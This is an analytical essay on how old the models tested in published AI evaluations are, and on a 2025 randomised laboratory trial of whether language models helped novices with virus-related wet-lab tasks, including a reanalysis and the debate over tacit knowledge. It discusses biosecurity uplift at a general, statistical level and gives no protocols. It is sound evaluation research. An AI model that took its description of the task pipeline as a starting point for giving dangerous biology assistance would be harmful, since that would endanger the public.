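### Why randomised trials test older models

Bin Tareaf and colleagues found 84 randomised trials, of which 58 named a model. The median trial named a model released seven quarters (21 months) before publication, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. After adjusting for publication date, they estimate that trials tested models 4.62 quarters older than those in other studies (95% interval 3.62 to 5.63).

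The estimate of 4.62 quarters compares medians. An analysis of means put the difference at 1.57 quarters, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two estimates probably differ because trials fall into two clusters, one using very old models and the other using fairly recent ones. When slightly more than half of the trials are in the old cluster, the median falls in that cluster, while the mean falls between the two. Many trials do seem to test old models, but 4.62 quarters is not a good estimate for every trial.

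Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials test older models mainly because of which models researchers choose, not because models age during the one to two years between a trial's design and publication. If the delay were the main cause, they reason, trials should also look older when one considers only model families that still get updates. Among those studies, trials differed from the rest by just 0.02 quarters (95% interval −0.50 to 0.55). However, 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, meaning one with no release since 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. They consider the choice of model easier to fix than the length of a trial.

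The argument is weaker than it looks because only 22 trials named a model family that still gets updates. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that this is too few to rule out some effect of slowness.

The measure also hides delays in these trials. If a team tested the original GPT-4 in spring 2023 and published in July 2025, the measured lag would be one quarter instead of ten, because the GPT-4 family had a new release, GPT-4.1, in the second quarter of 2025. Half of the 22 trials named GPT-4, so finding no extra lag among them is weak evidence of how long they took.

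A discontinued model was not necessarily a bad choice. A team that picked ChatGPT in early 2023 was using a new product. If the team published in 2025, its study would appear in the audit as a trial of a discontinued family, and the model's age would be attributed to model choice, although the cause was the two-year delay. Separating choice from delay requires the start date of each trial and the best model available on that date. Temporal lag measures this, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues worked from titles and abstracts, which rarely give start dates.

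Trials were also the least specific about which model they tested. Half of the trials that named a model gave a version or equivalent detail in the title or abstract, versus 83% of studies that compared models with each other. Some trials that appear to use GPT-3.5 could therefore have used a newer model.

### Model age in 40 papers

The third audit, Iacono's *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), is far smaller. It measures model age in 40 empirical papers and reports from July 2025 to July 2026, chosen to cover a wide range of tasks. Iacono published the coding for each one, so readers can check the audit line by line.

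The median model age was 281 days, and the middle half of the records ranged from 75 to 478 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. The one remaining record, a report from OpenAI, came out 49 days after its newest model. In 35 of the 40 records, at least one tested model family had a public successor by the day of publication.

Publication delay alone can add months to the age of the models in an evaluation. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Persian medical board exams in internal medicine and surgery in September 2025. Their article on internal medicine appeared that December, when GPT-5 was 118 days old. Their article on surgery appeared the following May, when GPT-5 was 274 days old. The 156-day difference came entirely from the second article taking longer to publish.

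In other cases, the choice of model also contributed to the age of the models tested. Colbran and colleagues studied how students saw a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, which was 758 days old when the article appeared. They used GPT-5 to polish the manuscript's language but didn't test it with students. Preprints don't always test recent models either. Three from 15 July 2026 tested only models that were at least 455 days old.

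Only three records clearly refreshed their results by rerunning some or all of the tests on a newer model. In 2023 and 2024, Kliem and colleagues tested ChatGPT's advice on treating prolonged seizures, and they added GPT-4o and GPT-5 shortly before publication in August 2025. They ran the models different numbers of times, which makes the results harder to compare. Patel and colleagues tested a series of GPT models, up to GPT-5, on medical cases, although GPT-5.2 was out by the time they published. The third version of DevBench, a coding benchmark, updated the models but also changed how the benchmark was built, so a change in scores could come from either.

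Iacono warns against treating any of these figures as rates for the whole field. One person selected and coded the papers, using a language model to help with the search, and all 40 happen to include an OpenAI system. The gap between journals and preprints could partly reflect which papers ended up in the sample, but it fits Bin Tareaf and colleagues' finding that preprints name more recent models than most other kinds of study.

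### Comparing the three measures

| | Gringras and Salahshoor | Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Iacono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a measurement | 12,668 | 5,775 | 40 |
| Field | Medicine, law, coding, education, science and others | Medicine | Mixed |
| What they measure | Capability gap to the best available model | Time since the model's release | Time since the model's release |
| Measured at | Testing, on a stated or assumed date | Publication | Publication |
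| Main result | Median 10.45 ECI points | Mean 6.08 quarters in mid-2026 | Median 281 days |

A study can have a large capability gap and a low model age, or the reverse. If a team tests a small, cheap model the week it launches and posts the results at once, the capability gap is large but the model age is only a few days. If a team tests the best model in the world and then spends two years in peer review, there is no gap at testing but the model age is two years.

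The 6.08 quarters that Bin Tareaf and colleagues report for medicine, about 550 days, is nearly twice Iacono's median. Their figure is a mean, which a few very old models can raise, and it includes reviews and commentaries, which Iacono left out. Their handling of "ChatGPT" probably adds to the difference.

Iacono's records also provide evidence about the disputed 180 days. The surgery exam results were published about eight months after testing. Cheung and Zhang, who studied how GPT-4o describes the nature of science, questioned the model in October 2024 and published in February 2026, almost 16 months later. Other papers in the set had much shorter delays, so these examples don't establish a typical delay, but they make one longer than 180 days plausible. If delays of this kind are common, the true median gap at testing is closer to 3.5 points than to 10.45.

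### Old models and wrong findings

None of the three audits repeated an old study with a new model, so they can't show how many conclusions would change. Gringras and Salahshoor note that a study's conclusions aren't necessarily wrong because its models were behind the frontier. They had expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to use weaker models, which would suggest that old models were behind many of the reported failures. They didn't find this. Negative papers were on average 0.29 points closer to the frontier than positive ones, with an interval from 0.79 closer to 0.20 further away.

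A finding can also be correct but out of date. Iacono cites OpenAI's figures for SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 74.9%. The two tests used different set-ups, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the models. The claim that GPT-4o fails on most of these problems is still true, but the same claim about "AI" stopped being true when GPT-5 came out. Findings that depend less on a model's capability, such as how students come to trust a chatbot, may last longer.

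Nobody has audited uplift studies of dangerous capabilities as a group, so the existing audits do not show how old the models in those studies are. Many of the studies would not qualify for the audits. Gringras and Salahshoor excluded papers that test only unreleased models. They also excluded reports published outside journals and the main preprint servers, as those from companies and policy institutes often are. PubMed does not index system cards either.

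The averages probably don't apply well to uplift evaluations. System cards can come out on release day, while an independent laboratory trial requires recruiting participants, supervising them for weeks and writing up the results, so the model it tests could easily be a year old or more by publication. There are few enough uplift trials to look up the dates of each one.

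## What did the largest laboratory trial of novice uplift find, and about which models?

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest trial of novice uplift in a real laboratory. It recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little laboratory experience, gave half of them the then-leading language models, and recorded how far everyone got in eight weeks with techniques for making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models did not significantly raise the number of people who finished.

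### How the trial worked

The tasks modelled the route from a known genetic sequence to a working virus, using only harmless materials. After a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, participants faced three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus in cells. In a final task, they measured the amount of RNA in a sample. The primary outcome, which the researchers chose in advance as their main test, was success at all three core tasks.

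Participants received a goal for each task, but no protocol, no training except in safety, and no advice on which materials to choose. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to the control arm and 77 to the arm with language models. People in the control arm could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read online forums but not post on them. The team blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, so "internet only" is much less ambiguous here than usual. Four people in the control arm admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

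The other arm had the same internet access plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, so such blocking can't explain a weak result. Participants in both arms took a four-hour course in using language models before random assignment.

The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm they came from, and the team fixed its statistical plan before learning who had been in which arm. After the trial, the team lowered the threshold for virus production because participants had received too little of a starting material to meet the original one. The team made this change before the unblinding too, so nobody could have chosen the new threshold to favour one arm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but,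 according to Hong and colleagues, had no authority over the design.

The novices in this trial were mostly bright students who had spent little time in a laboratory, and other beginners might do worse. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. The 127 who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, on a scale where the average person scores 100.

### Who finished

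| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Warm-up: measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Core: cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Core: DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Core: virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
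| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Four people with language models and five without achieved the primary outcome. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The data are compatible with anything from the models cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Cell culture gave the clearest sign of uplift. The difference of 13.6 percentage points had a P value of 0.059, just short of significance on a one-sided test. Because a one-sided test checks only for improvement, an improvement reaches significance more easily than on the usual two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with language models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because participants chose whether to keep attending, although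 each arm lost about the same number. Participants with language models also succeeded about six days sooner, averaged over the length of the trial, and needed fewer attempts.

Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to the models improved performance in cell culture, meaning the time and attempts needed. They didn't correct for the number of tests across the individual tasks, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one looks good by chance. The cell culture result is suggestive but would need to be replicated to be convincing.

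### Two intervals that end at 2.62

Most tasks had too few successes to show much on their own, so Hong and colleagues added an analysis, not planned in advance, that combines all five. They fitted a statistical model rather than adding up the successes, which would have let the easy tasks dominate. In it, each task has its own difficulty and its own effect of AI access, but the five effects vary around a shared average, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws partly on the results of the others. It also includes a skill level for each participant, since somebody who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at the next.

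From this they predicted the effect of language models on a typical new task of the same kind. The predicted risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside the credible interval.

This interval and the one for the primary outcome both end at 2.62 by coincidence. The primary outcome's interval, 0.24 to 2.62, is for finishing all three core tasks and is based on nine successes. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is for succeeding at one typical task and uses every participant's results on all five tasks. Quoting 1.42 as the trial's main finding would replace the team's registered test with one it added later.

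Hong and colleagues treat 2.62 as a likely ceiling on the average uplift per task. Uplift over a whole project could be higher, because gains can compound. If a language model multiplied success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, the share of people who completed all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. The real tasks weren't independent, and the same statistical model gave 1.32 for the core sequence, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's summary for general readers gives this interval, rounded, right after the 5% and 7% success rates. A reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty in the raw comparison of those rates, which is much greater.

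### Progress short of the finish

Final success is a crude measure when almost everyone fails, so the team also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the model arm than of the control arm reached the step. The exception was completing DNA assembly. Active Site's summary reports 16 of 17 steps, evidently using a different count. Hong and colleagues estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people get further.

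The "21 of 22" figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Everyone who completes a task has passed all its earlier steps, so one early lead can be counted several times. The early steps also include starting the task and asking for materials. In DNA assembly, participants with language models first requested materials sooner than the control arm, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. The models seem to have helped people start tasks more than they helped them do the tasks correctly.

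The team had also set one intermediate milestone for each task in advance, which makes a fairer test. The model arm was ahead in cell culture (75.3% against 64.5%), DNA assembly (28.6% against 23.7%) and RNA measurement (18.2% against 9.2%). Both arms were at 13% in virus production. None of these differences was significant.

In the chat logs, participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents for DNA assembly, which may explain why the benefit varied. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models' answers often looked plausible but were wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues re-examined the transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and also found frequent bad advice.

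Participants may also have got less help from the models than they could have. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded a photograph, although judging whether cells look healthy is a visual skill. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with language models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

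The trial can't show whether people who relied heavily on their chatbots did better than those who used them sparingly, though Hindustan Times reports that they did not. For cell culture, the interval for the estimated relation between use and success ran from clearly negative to strongly positive. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

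### Why the trial could miss a real effect

When the team planned the trial, it assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core tasks. With those rates, about 75 people per arm would give a 90% chance of a significant result. The rates came from simulations that assumed a success rate for each task. These assumptions were least accurate for DNA assembly, where the team expected language models to raise success from 58.5% to 85.5%, the largest expected gain of the three tasks. The actual rates for that task were 18% without the models and 16% with them.

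Low success rates weaken a trial because there is less to compare. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with the control arm's actual rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the control arm, five people succeeded and 71 did not:

odds = 5 / 71 ≈ 0.070

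If language models had doubled the odds of finishing, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to 12.3%. Tripling the odds would have raised it to 17.4%. A trial of this size would have missed the increase to 12.3% about two times in three.

The result rules out the effect the team had planned for when measured in percentage points, but not when measured as a ratio. The expected gain was 21.6 percentage points. The observed difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, well below the expected gain. As a ratio, the expected effect was 40.4 / 18.8, or 2.15, which lies inside the interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the models did not help an extra fifth of these novices complete the core tasks in eight weeks, but little evidence against the possibility that they doubled a small chance of success.

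For biosecurity, the ratio may matter more. If many people attempt something dangerous and few succeed, doubling each person's chance of success doubles the expected number of successes, even though most attempts still fail.

### The age of the models

| Event | Date | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Trial starts with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others | 26 June 2025 | 237 |
| Participants get GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 195 |
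| Participants get Claude Opus 4.1 | 18 August 2025 | 184 |
| Trial ends | 22 August 2025 | 180 |
| Hong and colleagues publish | 18 February 2026 | 0 |

In the terms of Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, this trial had almost no temporal lag. The team picked companies whose models did best on biology benchmarks, offered participants those companies' current models, and added GPT-5 on the day OpenAI released it. Luca Righetti, another senior author, wrote for METR (2026) that the study took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The long preparation did not make the models older, because participants used whatever was current once they were in the laboratory.

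The late additions make the trial look slightly newer than it is. Its model age of 195 days is counted from the release of GPT-5, but participants had GPT-5 only from the 28th of 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 only from the 35th (the paper calls sessions "days"). For most of the trial, the strongest OpenAI reasoning model available was o3, released in April 2025, ten months before publication.

OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the text that participants received from language models, Gemini 2.5 produced 32.6%, and Claude models produced 25.7%. Participants could switch between models at will, so the trial measured the effect of having all of them available, not how much o3 or any other single model helped.

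The publication lag was 180 days, the same delay that Gringras and Salahshoor assumed for papers without a test date. Righetti counts four frontier models launched during the trial, and Hindustan Times reports another four, with better biological capabilities, released in the six months before publication.

Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of how far o3 trailed the frontier. OpenAI released o3 after o1, which scores 142.3, and before GPT-5, which scores 150, so o3 should fall between them. A straight line from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, at 167 in September 2026, puts the frontier at about 158 on the day the results came out. By this estimate, o3 was 8 to 16 points behind at publication and is 17 to 25 points behind GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra has since come out, so the gap may now be wider. The gap in laboratory biology could be larger or smaller.

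### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a companion survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the results were known, 77 people predicted the share of each arm that would complete the core tasks. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

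| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecast fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters predicted best and virologists worst, but they warn that the groups were small, and none of the differences they tested was significant. The ranking also depends on the measure. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed at all, but their medians imply the smallest relative effect of language models, an increase of a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists may therefore have been the least wrong about uplift, as opposed to the difficulty of the work.

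The summary by Parry and colleagues overstates the surprise. It reports 27% and 5% as the predicted and actual improvement, but these are success rates in the model arm. The two medians imply an improvement of 15 percentage points.

The respondents also estimated the chance that in 2028 a human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change is reasonable because the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

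Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters what a repeat of the trial with newer models would find. The median forecast for the model arm was a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found 25% success with language models and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore thought such trials informative, but expected little change in the next few years. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have recently risen faster than most forecasters expected, and success rates in the trial could do the same.

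### How far the result extends

Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their paper's title and in the conclusion of its abstract. They advise against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They mention that specialised biology tools have appeared since the trial, people are getting better at using language models, and somebody could build more convenient software on top of the models.

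The trial would have other limits even if models had not improved since. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They did the core tasks as separate exercises rather than as one project, and the team had simplified some steps. Participants also chose which tasks to work on, and could attempt virus production only after succeeding with cells, so the results for individual tasks reflect both the effect of language models and differences in who attempted each task and when.

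The paper offers two explanations for the gap between strong benchmark scores and weak laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions, and novices may lack the background to get equally good help, in which case benchmarks exaggerate what novices gain. Four hours of training may also have been too little to teach people to use the models well. If so, the trial underestimates what practised users could do. Both explanations may be true, and the trial wasn't designed to separate them.

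The type of task probably matters too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which came out the same month, found substantial uplift for novices on work done at a computer. Expertise may also matter. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might gain more than novices.

Hindustan Times wrote that the models in the trial "provided no significant uplift", which is accurate only in the statistical sense of "significant". The same article calls the trial the first randomised one of its kind in a wet lab, but the paper claims only that it is the largest public one. The article also says some participants were able to "synthesise a virus", although they had completed separate exercises with a harmless virus.

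Rodriguez and colleagues recall that some commentators took the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. Which explanation is right affects how long the finding will hold, because a better model can correct bad advice but may do little for a novice's lack of practice. In the title of their own analysis, Rodriguez and colleagues ask why language models "didn't" uplift novices, which treats a null result as an established absence of effect and leaves out the year.

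Even people close to the trial sometimes treat its result as current. In a post for METR, Righetti calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025 and proposes repeating such trials every six months, but later describes the trial as evidence that "current" risk from AI in biology is lower than most experts had thought. The post appeared on 19 February 2026, and no participant had used the models that were current by then.

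## Would newer models have changed that trial's result?

The null result that Hong and colleagues reported could reflect the novices' lack of tacit knowledge or the models' bad advice. If the lack of tacit knowledge was the obstacle, better advice in writing would have helped little, and a repeat with 2026 models should give a similar result. But if bad advice was the obstacle, the result could have gone out of date as soon as developers released models that gave correct advice.

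Success rates can't separate these explanations, because an experiment can fail through a bad plan or poor technique. In a reanalysis published in November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND used participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to try to separate the explanations.

### What the notebooks showed

Rodriguez and colleagues started with DNA assembly, the only task in which people with language models succeeded less often than the control arm. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join, from a bank of 17, and how to join them. The team picked this computer-only step because everything afterwards depended on it, because they expected a model with enough context to get it right, and because the notebooks made the choices easy to verify.

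In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the model arm requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to make the correct product. By that coding, the other 44 had the right materials and still failed, which looks like strong evidence that hands-on skill was the obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had requested incorrect pieces of DNA along with the correct ones, so their requests don't show that they knew which pieces to use. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded all participants by what they combined in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

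| People with language models who | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | not coded | 29 |
| Made the correct product | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a correct choice | 12 / 56 = 21% | 12 / 29 = 41% |

The recoding changes the apparent cause of most failures. Among the 48 people who requested materials but didn't succeed, the original coding attributed four failures to the choice of materials and 44 to the laboratory work. After recoding, 31 people had a plan that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but failed anyway. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, with bad plans accounting for about two-thirds of these failures.

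### Why 41% may be too high

Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the hands-on step "could be as high as" 41%. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people with unworkable plans would have failed in the laboratory even with workable plans.

There is some reason to think that the other 31 people would have failed more often, even with a workable plan. Participants were randomly assigned to use a language model, but chance didn't decide who ended up with a workable plan. The 29 people who did may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and so better at laboratory work too. Hong and colleagues found that people in the control arm with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The relation was similar in the model arm, but not statistically significant. If the same ability helps people both plan and carry out an experiment,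 41% overstates how often the other 31 would have succeeded.

Coding people by their last attempt could also raise the figure. Someone might start with a workable plan, make a mistake in the laboratory, wrongly blame the plan and switch to a bad one. The recoding counts this person as having chosen badly, although poor technique caused the original failure. The opposite error is also possible, since someone who found the right plan in the last week had little time to practise it. With only 29 people, the 95% interval around 41% runs from about 26% to 59%.

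### How 2026 models did

Researchers can test whether a newer model would have given better advice by asking it participants' questions from the trial transcripts and marking its answers against the known solution. This replay is much cheaper than a new trial, so researchers could repeat it with every release. It also uses novices' questions, unlike most biology benchmarks.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also performed much worse with low-quality prompts. This could matter a great deal for novices, who may leave out information the model needs because they do not know it is relevant. The team concludes that future studies with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

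Other evidence suggests that models have improved at hard biology problems. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers think are the most relevant to real-world risk.

Not every 2026 model is reliable at planning DNA assembly. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, includes a check of its own grading. On one design problem in that check, answers from Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed, while Gemini 4 Argon gave some answers that passed and one that failed. On another problem, answers from Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3 failed even after the graders allowed for differences in how answers were expressed. These individual answers don't give success rates, but they suggest that a novice's chance of getting a correct plan in 2026 would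 still depend on which model they used, and sometimes on luck.

Replaying a participant's recorded questions to a newer model is realistic only until its answers diverge from the old model's. After that, the participant would have asked different questions, which the old transcript doesn't contain. Researchers can replay a later question along with the conversation that led up to it, but that conversation includes the old model's mistakes. They would then be testing whether the new model notices those mistakes, not whether it gives good advice from the start.

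The choice of questions can also exaggerate progress. If researchers replay only the questions that the old model got wrong, they give it a score of zero, even though it would probably do better on a second try because its answers vary. In a fair comparison, researchers would ask both models the same questions several times, include questions that the old model got right, and test both models under the same conditions. The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so a 2026 model that refuses to answer would score badly for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of biology.

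Even a correct answer helps only if the participant believes it and can act on it. Replay can't measure either.

### What better advice could have changed

The recoded numbers allow a rough estimate of how much a better model could have changed the result for DNA assembly. Suppose the model had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials. The 29 who already had one would still have had 12 successes. The outcome depends on how often the other 31 would have succeeded in the laboratory. In the control arm, 14 of 76 people (18%) succeeded.

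| Assumed success rate of the other 31 | Successes out of 77 | Success rate | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 16% | 0.85 |
| 21%, half the rate of the 29 | 18 | 23% | 1.3 |
| 41%, the same rate as the 29 | 25 | 32% | 1.8 |

The last row assumes that the people who chose badly were just as good at laboratory work as those who chose well. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio would run from 0.99 to 3.1, just short of significance. Better planning advice could have turned a slight disadvantage into a sizeable benefit, and the trial might still have reported a null result for this task. The table doesn't account for the possibility that a better model might also have encouraged some of the 17 people who never requested materials to start.

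The effect on the trial's primary outcome would have been smaller, because participants also had to succeed at cell culture and virus production. In the model arm, 14 people produced the virus, and four of them completed all three core tasks. If 41% of the other ten had also managed DNA assembly, about eight people would have completed all three tasks, or 10% of the arm, compared with 6.6% of the control arm. That is a little above the 7% that forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected from a repeat in 2026. The estimate assumes the same number of people would have produced the virus, so it would be too low if a newer model also gave better advice on that task, or if people who finished DNA assembly sooner spent the extra time on it.

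These estimates all concern the model arm, and bad advice there doesn't explain why the two arms did about equally well. People in the control arm had no model, but they could have reached wrong conclusions from their own searches. Comparing the arms would require recoding the control arm's notebooks in the same way. The two arms' similar rates of correct requests can't replace that comparison, because that measure turned out to be misleading.

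Such a recoding could support very different conclusions. If 40 people in the control arm had used a workable plan, searching the web would have been a better way to plan than asking a model, and the success rate in the laboratory among them would be 14 / 40 = 35%, close to the model arm's 41%. If only 20 had used a workable plan, the models would have helped with planning, but the control arm's rate would be 14 / 20 = 70%, and it would be unclear why people with models did so much worse once they had a workable plan.

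### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The case for tacit knowledge also has support from outside this trial. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and waiting. A researcher has to work out why one delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next, and a textbook alone can't teach that. If he is right, someone with perfect instructions could still be stuck for a long time.

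SecureBio published a reply to this position nine days before the reanalysis. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills that differ enormously in how hard they are to learn. They distinguish somatic knowledge, such as muscle memory, from "weak" tacit knowledge, which experts could write down but often haven't, and from communal knowledge, which is spread across people who work together.

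Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping samples sterile, in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol in the right order takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common problems such as contamination. Learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, so inexperience offers less protection than people assume.

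They argue that basic skills are within reach, noting that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. About 7,500 students engineer biological systems each year for iGEM, an international competition, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers, classmates and tested protocols. The trial's participants had none of these, and someone working in secret might not have them either.

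The trial itself supports part of SecureBio's argument. About four in five novices in each arm passed the warm-up in measuring liquids, and more than half of the control arm succeeded at cell culture without a model or a teacher. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, or about four weeks of full-time work. On Jia and colleagues' scale, that is enough time to learn manual techniques but barely enough to learn to run a whole protocol. Some of the 17 people who failed despite having a workable plan may have needed more practice, which an attacker could get by continuing past the trial's eight weeks.

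The UK AI Security Institute has evidence for the same conclusion. Its internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks when they have access to language models, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This finding counts against the idea that no amount of text can get a beginner through laboratory work, but it doesn't show how much the models contributed, since some novices in the Active Site trial also succeeded at hard tasks without them.

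Newer models should help most with weak tacit knowledge, because experts can put it into words. Troubleshooting, Imperiale's example, is partly this kind of knowledge. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best models are up to 90% better than human experts at providing troubleshooting support for wet-lab experiments. But a novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it before a model can help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks, points out that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Benchmarks built from the images that scientists select for their papers may miss this. A model may therefore do much worse with a beginner's blurry photograph than with a clear description of the problem.

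The dispute is partly about which skills matter for causing harm, and the trial can't settle that. SecureBio's claim that basic skills are enough for the simplest route is hard to test in public, because the most convincing evidence would be a description of the route. The reply and the reanalysis aren't fully independent, since Nelly Mak worked on both.

### What a repeat trial would decide

Active Site committed to repeating its study when it published the first results, and a new one seems to be well advanced. According to MATS's *Active Site*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, the organisation expects to have data from a 2026 novice uplift study by the time the programme starts. The data will include chat logs, weekly notebook entries, surveys and results for each task.

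The share of people who finish all the core tasks may not be a very informative measure. If the true rates were 10% with models and 6.6% without, as in the estimate above, a trial would need more than 800 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DNA assembly alone is a more promising measure, because detecting a rise from 18% to 32% would take about 150 people per arm, roughly twice as many as in 2025.

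A difference in planning would take the fewest people to detect. In 2025, 29 of the 77 people in the model arm (38%) used a workable plan. If 2026 models raised that to 78%, the rate if all 60 people who requested materials had used one, about 25 people per arm would probably be enough to show the difference from an arm using mid-2025 models. If more people had workable plans and more of them also completed the assembly, bad advice would have been a major cause of the earlier failures. If the plans improved but the number of completed assemblies barely changed, hands-on skill would look like the main obstacle. The team would need to code the plans in both arms from participants' notebooks and set the coding rules before seeing the results.

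Such a trial will also become outdated. Righetti, writing for METR, points out that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. Active Site is therefore also considering ways to predict results for models its participants never used. One project proposed on the MATS page would combine data from the 2026 study and earlier ones to model how participants might have done with a different language model. Researchers would then check the predictions against real results kept out of the analysis.

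The same check would be a good test of transcript replay. Researchers could put the 2025 participants' questions to the models used in the 2026 study, predict how many of that study's participants would reach a workable plan, and compare the prediction with the notebooks. If the prediction was accurate, replay could give a reasonable early estimate of how each new release would affect planning. Researchers would still need laboratory trials to find out how many people could carry out the plan.

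## Has measured biological uplift grown with newer models?

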